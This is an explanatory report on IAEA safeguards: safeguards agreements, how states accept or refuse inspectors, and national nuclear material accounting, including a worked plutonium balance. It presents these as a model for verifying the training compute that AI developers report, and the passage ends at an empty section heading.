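# IAEA inspectors and national nuclear accounting as a model for verifying AI training compute

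## What are IAEA safeguards, and why compare them with checks on AI compute?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn it to weapons. Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring it uses to check whether a state is keeping its nuclear commitments. Inspectors examine a plant's records, weigh and sample its uranium or plutonium, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

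Some governments now want to know how much computation goes into training artificial intelligence models, because the models trained with the most computation tend to be the most capable. Someone has to check any rule about that amount, but the company that did the training holds the records. IAEA inspectors have a similar problem. The plant operator takes the measurements, the state keeps the accounts, and the inspectors have limited time to decide whether to believe them. They have been doing this since 1962, so their rules have been tested for decades. The comparison is imperfect because a finished computation leaves behind only records and a trained model, with no material like plutonium for an inspector to weigh.

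### From the Statute to INFCIRC/153

The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada made the first international call for nuclear safeguards in November 1945. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) recall in *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism* that the leaders conceded in the same declaration that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons. The United Nations took up the question in 1946 but could not agree on an organisation, so countries that exported reactors and uranium made their own arrangements. Buyers promised peaceful use, and some sellers sent inspectors to check. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953 revived the international plan, and the IAEA was founded in 1957.

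The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, lets the agency apply safeguards to materials, equipment and help that it provides, and to other nuclear activities when the states concerned ask for it (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). The Statute doesn't require any state to ask, and safeguards were correspondingly limited at first. In 1959 the agency wrote procedures for one research reactor in Japan, which ran on Canadian uranium supplied through the IAEA. In 1961 the Board of Governors, the agency's governing body, approved a general system for reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. By 1968 the Board had extended the rules to reactors of every size and to the plants that make reactor fuel or reprocess it after use.

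The obligation came with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The article also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material.

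Article III left the procedures to agreements that each state would negotiate with the agency. To keep those agreements alike, the Board approved a model in April 1971, and the agency published it in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. (INFCIRC is short for "information circular", the label on documents that the agency sends to all its members.) The model binds a state only once the state concludes an agreement that follows it. The agreement lasts as long as the state remains in the treaty. Any party may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

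### Three kinds of agreement

Nearly all states with safeguards have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, modelled on INFCIRC/153, which places all of their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. This includes everything a state should have declared, not only what it did declare, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). States with very little material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends many of the procedures. Under the original protocol, a state did not even have to accept inspectors. The IAEA's Board judged this a weakness in 2005 and rewrote the protocol. In June 2026, the EU told the Board that some states still hold the old text and that the agency can draw no conclusions about them (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

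India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and instead have item-specific agreements. These follow an older document, INFCIRC/66, whose text appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Such an agreement covers listed items, such as an imported reactor and its fuel, as well as any plutonium the reactor makes. Inspectors may have no right to enter a second reactor next door that the state built itself.

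The treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. It does not require them to accept safeguards, but each has signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which the state gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. These agreements were partly a matter of fairness, since other countries feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The agency also benefits because it can try out new methods and equipment at these facilities, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration notes in a primer on safeguards. These exemptions matter for AI because companies train most of the largest models in the United States and China, and neither country has ever had to open its whole nuclear industry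 to the IAEA.

### What the inspectors try to detect

INFCIRC/153 sets the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful activities for use in nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". Because unknown purposes count, inspectors need only show that material has left its declared use and that the state cannot explain where it went. They do not have to find a bomb programme or show what anyone intended.

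A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This amount depends on the material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 counts as highly enriched.

| Material | Significant quantity |
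|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

For enriched uranium, a significant quantity counts only the uranium-235. In reactor fuel enriched to 5%, that comes to 1.5 tonnes of uranium.

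Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that these figures are used to set inspection goals. Inspectors should come often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between two visits. The figures allow for losses in processing and manufacture, though people often mistake them for the minimum that a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy, starting from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted that number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for it. This cost makes the threshold hard to change. Moore thinks this may leave a gap in safeguards if a state can make a weapon from less material than the agency aims to detect.

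### One declaration, from the plant to Vienna

Suppose a container of low-enriched uranium arrives at a factory that makes reactor fuel. The operator, usually a company or a state enterprise, weighs the container, has a sample analysed and enters the results in its books. The entry belongs to one material balance area, a defined part of the plant where staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or remains.

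The operator reports to a national authority, typically a ministry or nuclear regulator, which runs the state's accounting system and sends the figures to the IAEA. The IAEA's agreement is with the state, not the operator, and the state is responsible for the figures.

The report goes to the Secretariat, the agency's staff in Vienna under its Director General. Analysts compare it with the state's earlier reports. Inspectors, whom the state has accepted by name, visit the factory to read the books, count containers and take their own measurements. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency's safeguards department had about 850 people in the 2010s, including about 220 inspectors. More than 1,300 facilities and other locations were under safeguards in 2024, according to the IAEA. For each material balance area, the agency calculates the difference between the stock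 expected from the books and the stock physically measured, and gives the margin of error. Once a year it reports its conclusions about each state to the Board.

If the figures do not agree and the state cannot explain why, the inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a political body of 35 member states. Thirteen are chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and 22 are elected by the membership, and the Board decides such questions by a simple majority of those voting. If it finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the finding to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild: it can cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and suspend a member's privileges. Sanctions or military action are matters for the Security Council.

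Under INFCIRC/153, the Board may also report a state to the Security Council without proof of diversion, if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. On paper, therefore, a government cannot avoid being reported simply by keeping evidence from inspectors.

### Correct and complete

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. Suppose a state reports 1,000 kg of uranium at a plant and the inspectors find 1,000 kg there. The declaration is correct, but if another 50 kg lies in a building that the state never mentioned, it is incomplete, and even careful weighing at the plant will not reveal the undeclared 50 kg.

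According to the IAEA's glossary, safeguards under a comprehensive agreement aim to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at a declared site, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. An operator could carry out undeclared production by, for example, secretly putting extra uranium into a safeguarded reactor, letting it turn partly into plutonium, and taking it out.

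Completeness is much harder to test than correctness, because inspectors have no list of undeclared material to start from. For two decades the agency concentrated on declared material. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the Board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should test both, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. For 2025, the IAEA drew its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, for 75 states. The European Union noted that the evaluation was still going on for another 63 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol.

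### What makes verification public

In public verification, governments appoint the verifier and the verifier answers to them. The inspected party neither hires the verifier nor pays it directly. A company's financial auditor does not qualify, because the company hires and pays it. A national regulator's inspectors can qualify, even if a levy on the whole industry funds them, as long as no firm chooses its inspector or negotiates the fee.

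INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA from sharing what it learns during inspections, except for what the Board needs to know and summaries that the states concerned agree to release. The word "public" therefore does not refer to publishing results.

The IAEA fits the definition fairly well. Under its Statute, staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Members pay for safeguards through a common budget, on a scale modelled on their contributions to the United Nations, so an inspected member covers only part of the cost of its own inspection. A non-member with a safeguards agreement must refund the agency the full cost. The IAEA is less independent in its choice of inspectors, because it needs a state's consent before it can assign an inspector there.

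### Training compute, and why the figures may need checking

To train an AI model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until it performs well. This takes a vast number of additions and multiplications on numbers with fractional parts. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if they ran for 100 days at 40% of their top speed.

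At present, the figure for a model's training compute usually comes from its developer, who can have reasons to prefer a low one. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and extra duties follow. Competitors can also learn something from an accurate figure. Even a developer with no wish to mislead must decide whether to count abandoned runs, the computation that generated artificial training data, or later rounds of training that refine a finished model, and each choice changes the total. The nuclear distinction between correct and complete applies here too, since a company could report one training run accurately and leave out another. Someone who has only the company's figure cannot check what it includes or whether it is accurate.

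## Who chooses the inspectors, and how can a state refuse them?

Before an IAEA inspector can visit a nuclear plant, the Director General has to hire the inspector, the Board of Governors has to approve the appointment, and the state where the plant is located has to accept that person. The state can withdraw its acceptance years later without giving a reason, and the agency must then remove the inspector. In September 2023 Iran used this right to bar about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

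### Hiring and Board approval

Inspectors are international civil servants employed by the IAEA. The IAEA's Statute requires the Director General to put competence and integrity first when hiring, then to take account of what each member contributes to the agency and to recruit from as wide a range of countries as possible.

*The Agency's Inspectors* (IAEA, 1960) describes two rival proposals that the Board received in 1960, while the agency was drafting its first rules on inspectors. One would have restricted inspection to regular staff. Under the other, the Director General would have selected inspectors with the Board's approval. However, the country under inspection and any country that had supplied the agency with nuclear material or special equipment could each have insisted on adding an inspector of its own to the team. The Board put off the decision.

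In June 1961, the IAEA decided to use its own staff as inspectors. *The Agency's Inspectorate* (IAEA, 1961) sets out the procedure for appointing the Inspector General and every professional-grade officer in the inspection division. The Director General recommends candidates and appoints them after the Board approves their applications. Governments thus kept a joint say over individual appointments through the Board, but gave up the idea of placing their own people on inspection teams.

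An official whom the Board has approved becomes an inspector for a particular state only through a further procedure called designation. The 1961 document expressly separates designation from recruitment, so an inspector whom one state rejects keeps the job and can continue inspecting elsewhere.

### How a state accepts or refuses a name

The Statute gives states a weaker right than they now have. Article XII allows the agency to send inspectors it has designated "after consultation with" the state, which does not require the state's consent. The 1961 document added a right of refusal. The Director General would propose an inspector to the state and, if the state objected, then or later, would have to propose someone else. But the document was only a guide for negotiators, and was binding only where a state's own agreement adopted its terms.

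Ten years later, INFCIRC/153 made the right to refuse an inspector a standard term. Paragraph 9 requires the IAEA to obtain the state's consent to each designation. Under paragraph 85, the Director General writes to the government with the proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant details. The government has 30 days to reply. If it accepts, the Director General can designate the inspector and then informs the government. If it objects, the agency must propose one or more alternatives.

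The government can still object after the specialist has worked there for ten years, and the Director General must then withdraw the designation. The text neither requires the government to give a reason nor limits how many people it may turn down.

INFCIRC/153 also has no rule for a state that lets the 30 days pass without answering. Because the Director General may designate only officials whom the state has accepted, a state can keep an inspector waiting, deliberately or not, without ever refusing. The agreement prevents this only for the work done when it first takes effect, when inspectors have to check the state's opening inventory and the design of its plants. If the state and the agency cannot complete the designations for this work within 30 days, the agency sends inspectors on a temporary basis.

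Visas are a further hurdle. Paragraph 86 requires the state to grant or renew them "as quickly as possible", but sets no deadline and no minimum length of stay.

### Why silence came to count as acceptance

The Additional Protocol reversed the rule on a state's silence. Its Articles 11 and 12, which appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), differ from the older rules as follows.

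| | INFCIRC/153 | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 30 days from receiving the proposal | Three months from receiving notice of the Board's approval |
| If the state does not answer | No designation | The inspector counts as designated |
| Objection after designation | At any time | At any time |
| Visas, where the state requires them | As quickly as possible | Within one month of a request, for multiple entries, valid for at least a year |

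The protocol gives the state more time to respond, but the agency can now be sure of a result. Under Article 11, a notice counts as received seven days after the agency sends it by registered mail, so a government cannot delay the deadline by claiming that the letter never arrived. If the state does nothing, the agency has its inspector a little over three months after sending the notice.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reprints a paper that the Secretariat gave the Board in May 1996. The paper sorted the proposed reforms into those the agency could carry out under its existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. Simpler designation needed new authority, which makes sense given that INFCIRC/153 requires the state's acceptance. The Secretariat grouped it with measures for making better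 use of the existing system, such as sharing inspection work with national authorities, and listed the measures for finding hidden nuclear activities separately. That grouping suggests that the change, which left the veto in place, was meant to save time and paperwork.

INFCIRC/153 allows the agency to make some routine inspections without notice, but if inspectors must apply for a visa before every trip, the government knows to expect them. The Secretariat thought unannounced inspections required multiple-entry visas, long-term visas or visa-free travel, and that existing agreements already entitled it to ask for them. Its draft article on designation did not mention visas. The states that negotiated the final text added a separate article on visas, with a deadline and a minimum period of validity. They also gave states longer to reject an inspector than the two months the Secretariat had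 proposed.

The protocol was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025. It prevails where it conflicts with a state's safeguards agreement. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 but has never brought it into force, so the older procedure applies there, under a safeguards agreement that took effect on 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). The protocol's procedure would not have prevented the withdrawals of 2023, because Article 11 also lets a state end a designation at any time.

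### Protection, escorts and limits on site

Inspectors need some protection from the governments they inspect, which could otherwise pressure them by arresting or suing them over unwelcome findings. The Statute therefore grants the agency's staff whatever immunities they need to work independently, and leaves the details to a separate treaty, the IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959). In return, the agency must co-operate with national authorities to prevent abuse of these immunities and to help the courts and police do their work. Under paragraph 10 of INFCIRC/153, states that have not joined the 1959 agreement must still give inspectors enough protection to work effectively, and they may not get easier terms than the states that have joined.

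Before an announced inspection, the agency must tell the government which facilities it will visit and which inspectors it will send. For routine inspections, the minimum notice is 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for most other plants.

The state may also have its own representatives accompany the inspectors, as long as they do not delay or obstruct the work. The Additional Protocol gives the state the same right during the wider access it allows. Escorts can answer questions and steer inspectors away from unrelated secrets, but they see which records and containers interest the inspectors. The 1961 rules went further and let the state decide where inspectors crossed the border, which routes they took and how they travelled.

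Inspectors may not operate anything in the plant or give orders to its staff. If an inspector wants a sample from a tank and someone has to open a valve to take it, the inspector asks the operator to do so and watches. This rule is part of a broader duty in paragraph 87 of INFCIRC/153 not to delay the plant's construction or operation or affect its safety. The rule is sensible in a plant that handles radioactive solutions, but it means that inspectors depend on the people they are checking for many of the physical steps.

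### Refusals in practice

The agency does not normally publicise refusals, so the known cases probably understate how often states use the right. American law contains one standing restriction. For inspections under the Additional Protocol and related safeguards agreements, *22 USC 8162* denies entry to any inspector who is a national of a country that the Secretary of State has designated as a sponsor of terrorism. Unlike the procedure in INFCIRC/153, which deals with one person at a time, this law excludes a whole class of people in advance, whatever their record or expertise. It also makes the right to escort inspectors a duty by requiring US government personnel to accompany them at all times during visits under the protocol, and it orders the President to assess the counterintelligence risks.

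Iran's refusals have been more disruptive. In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme, Iran turned away 38 inspectors. The agency said it still had enough designated inspectors to do its work there. In June 2010, soon after another round of sanctions, Iran barred two more, accusing them of filing a false report. The agency defended both the inspectors and the report.

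On 16 September 2023, Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing the designation of several more inspectors. Director General Rafael Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, described them as among the agency's most experienced experts, with unique knowledge of enrichment technology. They had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. Iran had recently removed another experienced inspector. The statement did not name the inspectors or give their number, but it put the loss at about one third of the agency's core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran.

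Grossi accepted that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the step, but called Iran's use of it "disproportionate and unprecedented" and said the withdrawals directly and severely affected the agency's ability to inspect. They could be unprecedented in their effect even after the 38 refusals of 2007, because the damage depends on more than the number of inspectors lost. An agency with plenty of inspectors designated for a country can lose 38 and carry on, but losing a much smaller number can remove most of its expertise in one kind of plant.

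Iran's foreign ministry presented the withdrawals as a response to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which it accused of using the Board for political purposes. Days earlier, the four governments had led a call at the Board for Iran to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The ministry's complaint was about the conduct of governments, but the agency lost its specialists. Two days after the withdrawals, the four governments' representatives to the IAEA replied that Iran's actions would undermine the agency's ability to carry out safeguards effectively (*Joint Statement by the US, France, Germany, and the UK*, Iran Watch, 2023).

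The Board adopted no resolution on the matter until June 2024, almost nine months later, when it called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. Such a resolution cannot reinstate an inspector, because Iran must still accept any new designation. The dispute over individual inspectors has mattered less since the war of June 2025, because Iran then barred the agency from its enrichment sites altogether, according to UNB's *IAEA chief says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites under interim deal*.

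### Should a state have a veto?

A state has reason to want a veto over inspectors because it lets foreigners into plants that hold commercial and sometimes military secrets, and agrees to protect them from its own courts. Refusing a person it distrusts is one of its few remaining precautions. The Statute forbids inspectors to take instructions from their home governments, but the host cannot be sure that a particular inspector obeys. It can therefore reasonably worry about an inspector from a hostile country, even one who is honest.

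A state could also keep inspectors out without a formal veto by not issuing them visas. The designation procedure at least puts the state's answer on record and requires the agency to offer a replacement.

Consent probably also helps to bring states into the system. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, American leadership was essential to negotiating the Additional Protocol, yet American law bars some inspectors by nationality. Less enthusiastic governments would be unlikely to accept an agreement without the right to refuse inspectors if even a government that pressed for stronger inspections insists on it. The veto is also a smaller concession than the one the Board considered in 1960, because it lets a state remove names from the agency's list but not add its own people.

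The main objection is that inspectors are hard to replace. The agency's small inspectorate has to cover every type of facility worldwide, so losing even a few people who know enrichment plants well weakens it. A replacement may be just as well trained, but will not know how a particular plant normally runs, what its staff said about a discrepancy three years ago, or which explanation turned out to be wrong. Any inspectorate that draws on a small pool of specialists would have this weakness, including one for AI data centres.

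A veto may also weaken the independence of the inspectors who remain. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, has the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected". A state that need not give reasons can remove the inspector who asks the most awkward questions, and colleagues who notice may soften their own reports. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the IAEA's defence of the two inspectors whom Iran barred in 2010 is some evidence against it. Still, the incentive exists, and its effect would be hard to detect.

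A government can also easily reject every candidate from countries it dislikes, because INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to state each person's nationality. This is a nuisance if one government does it, but if many did, the agency would have to assign inspectors by nationality as much as by skill, even though the Statute requires it to put competence first when hiring them.

These objections apply much more strongly to late withdrawals than to early refusals. If a state refuses a new inspector, the agency loses some time and proposes someone else. Removing a person who has inspected the state's plants for years also deprives the agency of that person's knowledge, and the state can time the removal to punish the agency or its members. A rule could respect sovereignty and still treat the two differently, for instance by requiring reasons for a withdrawal or limiting how many a state may make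 in a year. Neither INFCIRC/153 nor the Additional Protocol makes this distinction.

### What limits abuse

Paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153 contains the only limit written specifically for a state's refusal of inspectors. If a state repeatedly refuses to accept inspectors, and the refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". The text does not define how many refusals count as repeated, or what action is appropriate. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a state that accepts inspectors and later removes several of them at once, because the text refers to refusing to accept a designation.

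Paragraph 9 also opens with a broader requirement that the state take the steps necessary for inspectors to do their job effectively. This gives the agency grounds to argue that a state's refusals defeat the purpose of the agreement, even when each one is lawful by itself. Grossi made a similar complaint in 2023, when he conceded Iran's legal right but said that its use of that right openly contradicted the co-operation that should exist between Iran and the agency.

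The agency can press that argument in two ways. The first is arbitration, which either side may request if negotiation fails to settle a dispute over how to apply the agreement. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chairman. If one side has not named its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one, so a state cannot block the tribunal by ignoring it. The tribunal's decisions bind both sides. It could in principle decide whether a mass withdrawal breaches the state's duty to let inspectors work.

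The other way is through the Board, which can demand immediate action from a state when it considers the action essential and urgent for verification, even if arbitration is still under way. If the loss of inspectors leaves the agency "not able to verify" a state, the Board can also report that state, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration.

These powers work best against a state that refuses every inspector. A more careful government could remove the most knowledgeable inspectors one or two at a time and promptly accept newcomers in their place. Inspections would continue on schedule, so the Director General would find it hard to show that the refusals had impeded them, even as the inspectors knew less and less about the plants.

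## What does a state's own accounting system do?

Inspectors start from the operator's measurements and the state's accounts, even at plants they know well. Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, requires each state to set up and maintain a system to account for and control all its nuclear material under safeguards. The agency checks that system's findings. Paragraph 31 requires the agency to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily.

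States also have their own reasons to keep such accounts. According to the IAEA's mid-1970s article *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, experts at a 1973 IAEA meeting in Tokyo concluded that a national system is there to stop diversion by "operators, individuals or groups" within the state. An employee might smuggle out plutonium, or a company might hide a loss. The IAEA must also consider that the government itself may be cheating. A government wants to catch thieves but has no reason to expose its own weapons programme, so its accounts are much better evidence about theft than about cheating by the government.

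### What the system must contain

Paragraph 32 requires the state to organise its accounts by material balance area. A plant may have one area or several, depending on its size. Staff measure material at key measurement points, such as a loading bay or a storage vault, where it is in a form they can measure. A state may ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors can then compare what goes into the step with what comes out, without studying the step itself.

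The state needs a way to measure all the nuclear material that a plant receives, produces, ships, loses or holds in stock. It must also estimate how wrong those measurements could be, because without a margin of error it cannot tell whether anything is missing. It needs procedures for taking stock, for resolving disagreements between the sender and receiver of a shipment, and for estimating material that builds up unmeasured, such as in pipes. It must also keep records and send reports for each area, and check that staff follow the rules.

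Operators keep two kinds of records for at least five years. The accounting records list every change in stock, every measurement used to work out the stock and every correction. The operating records describe how staff calibrated their instruments, took samples and tried to trace any loss. An inspector who doubts a figure in the accounts can use the operating records to see how staff arrived at it.

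Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. It does not cover mines and ore mills, although states must tell the IAEA about many imports and exports of less refined material.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares the system to financial accounting and stock control, but warns that the differences are vast. One obvious difference is that a plant can only estimate how much plutonium is dissolved in a tank, while a bank can count its cash exactly.

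### One plant through a year

Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel containing plutonium, and the whole plant is one material balance area. On 1 January its measured stock is 500 kg of plutonium. During the year it receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg in finished fuel.

When a delivery of nuclear material arrives on 3 March, the operator compares its own measurements with the supplier's figures and records the delivery by batch. A batch is a portion of material that staff handle as one unit and describe with one set of measurements. The state then sends the IAEA an inventory change report, which identifies each batch, the date and the area the material came from. The report is due within 30 days after the end of the month, so the state has until 30 April, about eight weeks after the delivery.

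The state must report some events sooner. If the plutonium comes from abroad and weighs more than 1 kg, the state must tell the IAEA by the day it takes responsibility for the material. If the state believes the plant may have lost more than an agreed amount, it must send a special report without delay.

Twice a year, the IAEA sends the state its own statement of the stock that the reports imply for each area. At the end of December, the staff take a physical inventory, measuring or estimating every batch in the plant. Within 30 days the state sends the IAEA a material balance report, with a physical inventory listing attached that sets out each batch separately. For this plant, the balance might look like this:

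| Entry in the material balance report | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Opening measured stock | 500 kg |
| Receipts, by the suppliers' figures | + 201 kg |
| Shipments | − 180 kg |
| Closing stock according to the books | 521 kg |
| Shipper/receiver difference | − 1 kg |
| Adjusted closing stock according to the books | 520 kg |
| Closing measured stock | 517 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 kg |

The suppliers reported sending 201 kg, but the plant measured only 200 kg on arrival, so the report corrects the books by 1 kg. Using the plant's own measurement of its receipts, the calculation is:

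Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing measured stock

500 kg + 200 kg − 180 kg − 517 kg = 3 kg

Real balances can have more entries, since a reactor creates plutonium and uses up uranium, and many plants discard waste after measuring it. The state records each change as an increase or a decrease. The method works because matter does not vanish, so whatever entered the plant has left, is still there or has escaped measurement. A balance for computing power would need a quantity that is equally hard to lose.

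### Is the 3 kg really missing?

Material can be unaccounted for even if no one took it. Some plutonium may be stuck inside equipment, a clerk may have mistyped a number, or the measurements may be slightly off. The amount unaccounted for can even be negative, which means that the plant appears to hold more than its books record.

To judge the 3 kg, an analyst needs to know how accurate the measurements are. Suppose each of the four figures has a standard deviation, or typical error, of 0.5%. That is 2.5 kg on the opening stock, 1.0 kg on the receipts, 0.9 kg on the shipments and 2.6 kg on the closing stock. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the analyst squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

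√(2.5² + 1.0² + 0.9² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.8 kg

A common test is whether the gap exceeds two standard deviations, which here is nearly 8 kg. At an honest plant, measurement error would push the gap past that limit, in one direction or the other, about one year in 20. A gap of 3 kg is therefore unremarkable. If the typical error were only 0.1%, the combined standard deviation would fall to about 0.8 kg, so the same 3 kg gap would be almost four standard deviations and the operator would have to explain it.

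A plant can pass the test even when material is missing. In the less accurate plant, a thief could take 3 kg and the accounts would still look normal. How much this matters depends on the material. Three kilograms of plutonium is more than a third of a significant quantity, while 3 kg of uranium enriched to 5% contains 150 grams of uranium-235, or one five-hundredth of a significant quantity.

Errors that always go in the same direction are harder to deal with because they never cancel. If the scale at the loading bay reads 0.5% too high, it adds 1 kg to this plant's gap every year. Analysts therefore look at trends as well as single results. Operators' measurements of loose material, such as powders and liquids, generally met international targets in 2018, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019). But the agency found signs of bias or poor measurement at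 some plants, where the discrepancies were too large or too persistent for ordinary error to explain.

Most of these difficulties don't arise at reactors, because their fuel comes in solid assemblies that staff can identify and count. A reactor's accounts are mainly a list of objects and their locations.

### Why accounting is not enough at large plants

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid to recover the plutonium. The more plutonium it handles, the more a small percentage error matters. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has an uncertainty of 1%, that uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the 1% is one standard deviation, the usual test would not flag a loss until it reached 160 kg. Measurements ten times as accurate would still leave an uncertainty of 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

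According to an IAEA article from the 1970s, a national system cannot aim to detect an amount smaller than two standard deviations. If that is too large compared with the amount needed for a bomb, the article's only remedies are to take stock more often or to divide the plant into smaller areas.

Monthly balances would help the imaginary plant considerably. It handles about 670 kg a month, so a 1% measurement error is 6.7 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. Analysts would notice a sudden loss within weeks. But a patient thief could take 5 kg a month, stay within the error and have 60 kg by the end of the year. Adding the monthly results together makes such a theft harder to hide, because random errors partly cancel, though a consistent bias does not. Smaller accounting areas help show where a loss occurred. More frequent balances and smaller areas both require more inspection work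 and more money, and stocktaking can interrupt production.

INFCIRC/153 therefore treats accounting as the fundamental measure but adds containment and surveillance. Containment uses walls, vessels and seals to limit how material can leave, and surveillance mostly means cameras. Both make the 80 kg uncertainty harder to exploit, though they don't reduce it. As long as the inspectors know about every way out, someone who removes plutonium has to break a seal or pass a camera, even if the loss would not show in the accounts.

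### What a national authority can make an operator do

The IAEA cannot fine a company or close a plant, so the state needs an authority that can. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) treats licensing as one of the most important tools such an authority has. An operator must show how it will measure and account for nuclear material before it may hold any. One country requires each facility to write a manual of its accounting procedures, and the authority audits the facility by checking that staff follow it. Licences can also cover hospitals and universities that hold small amounts of nuclear material.

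National inspectors can enter sites, take samples and compare records with stocks. In some countries, the national authority can seek a warrant to enter an unlicensed site. When an operator breaks the rules, the authority typically begins with a written notice and moves on to formal orders, more frequent inspections, fines, suspension of the licence or prosecution. It can skip the early steps if the violation is serious.

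The guide includes a case from the United States, where the authority is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In June 2000, staff at Millstone Unit 1, a closed reactor in Connecticut, compared their records with the contents of the reactor's used-fuel pool and found that two fuel rods were not in their recorded locations. After a long investigation, the company concluded that the rods had very likely gone to a licensed disposal site for low-level radioactive waste. The commission reviewed the investigation and agreed, but fined the company for failing to control and account for the rods.

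The commission then looked for the same problem elsewhere. Its inspectors found similar failings at two more plants, and another plant reported its own. The commission asked operators of power reactors and storage pools to confirm their records and look at every item of nuclear material in the pools. It used the replies to choose ten more sites, bringing the total number of inspections to 13. Typically, two inspectors spent four days at a site, checking a sample of the intact fuel assemblies and every loose rod or fragment. The commission took enforcement action at 12 of the 13 sites and judged four of those cases serious enough for stronger measures. Because it had picked most of the sites after reading the operators' replies, the failure rate across the industry may have been lower.

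Even counting objects, which is supposed to be the easy part of nuclear accounting, can miss lost material. At Millstone, workers had taken the two rods out of their original assemblies and put them in a separate container, so a count of whole assemblies would not have shown that the rods were missing. The IAEA does not check the accounts at most American reactors, so finding such mistakes is up to the operator and the domestic regulator. The agency reports that in 2018 it applied safeguards at only 11 of the 417 facilities that the five nuclear-weapon states had made available.

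### Why independence matters

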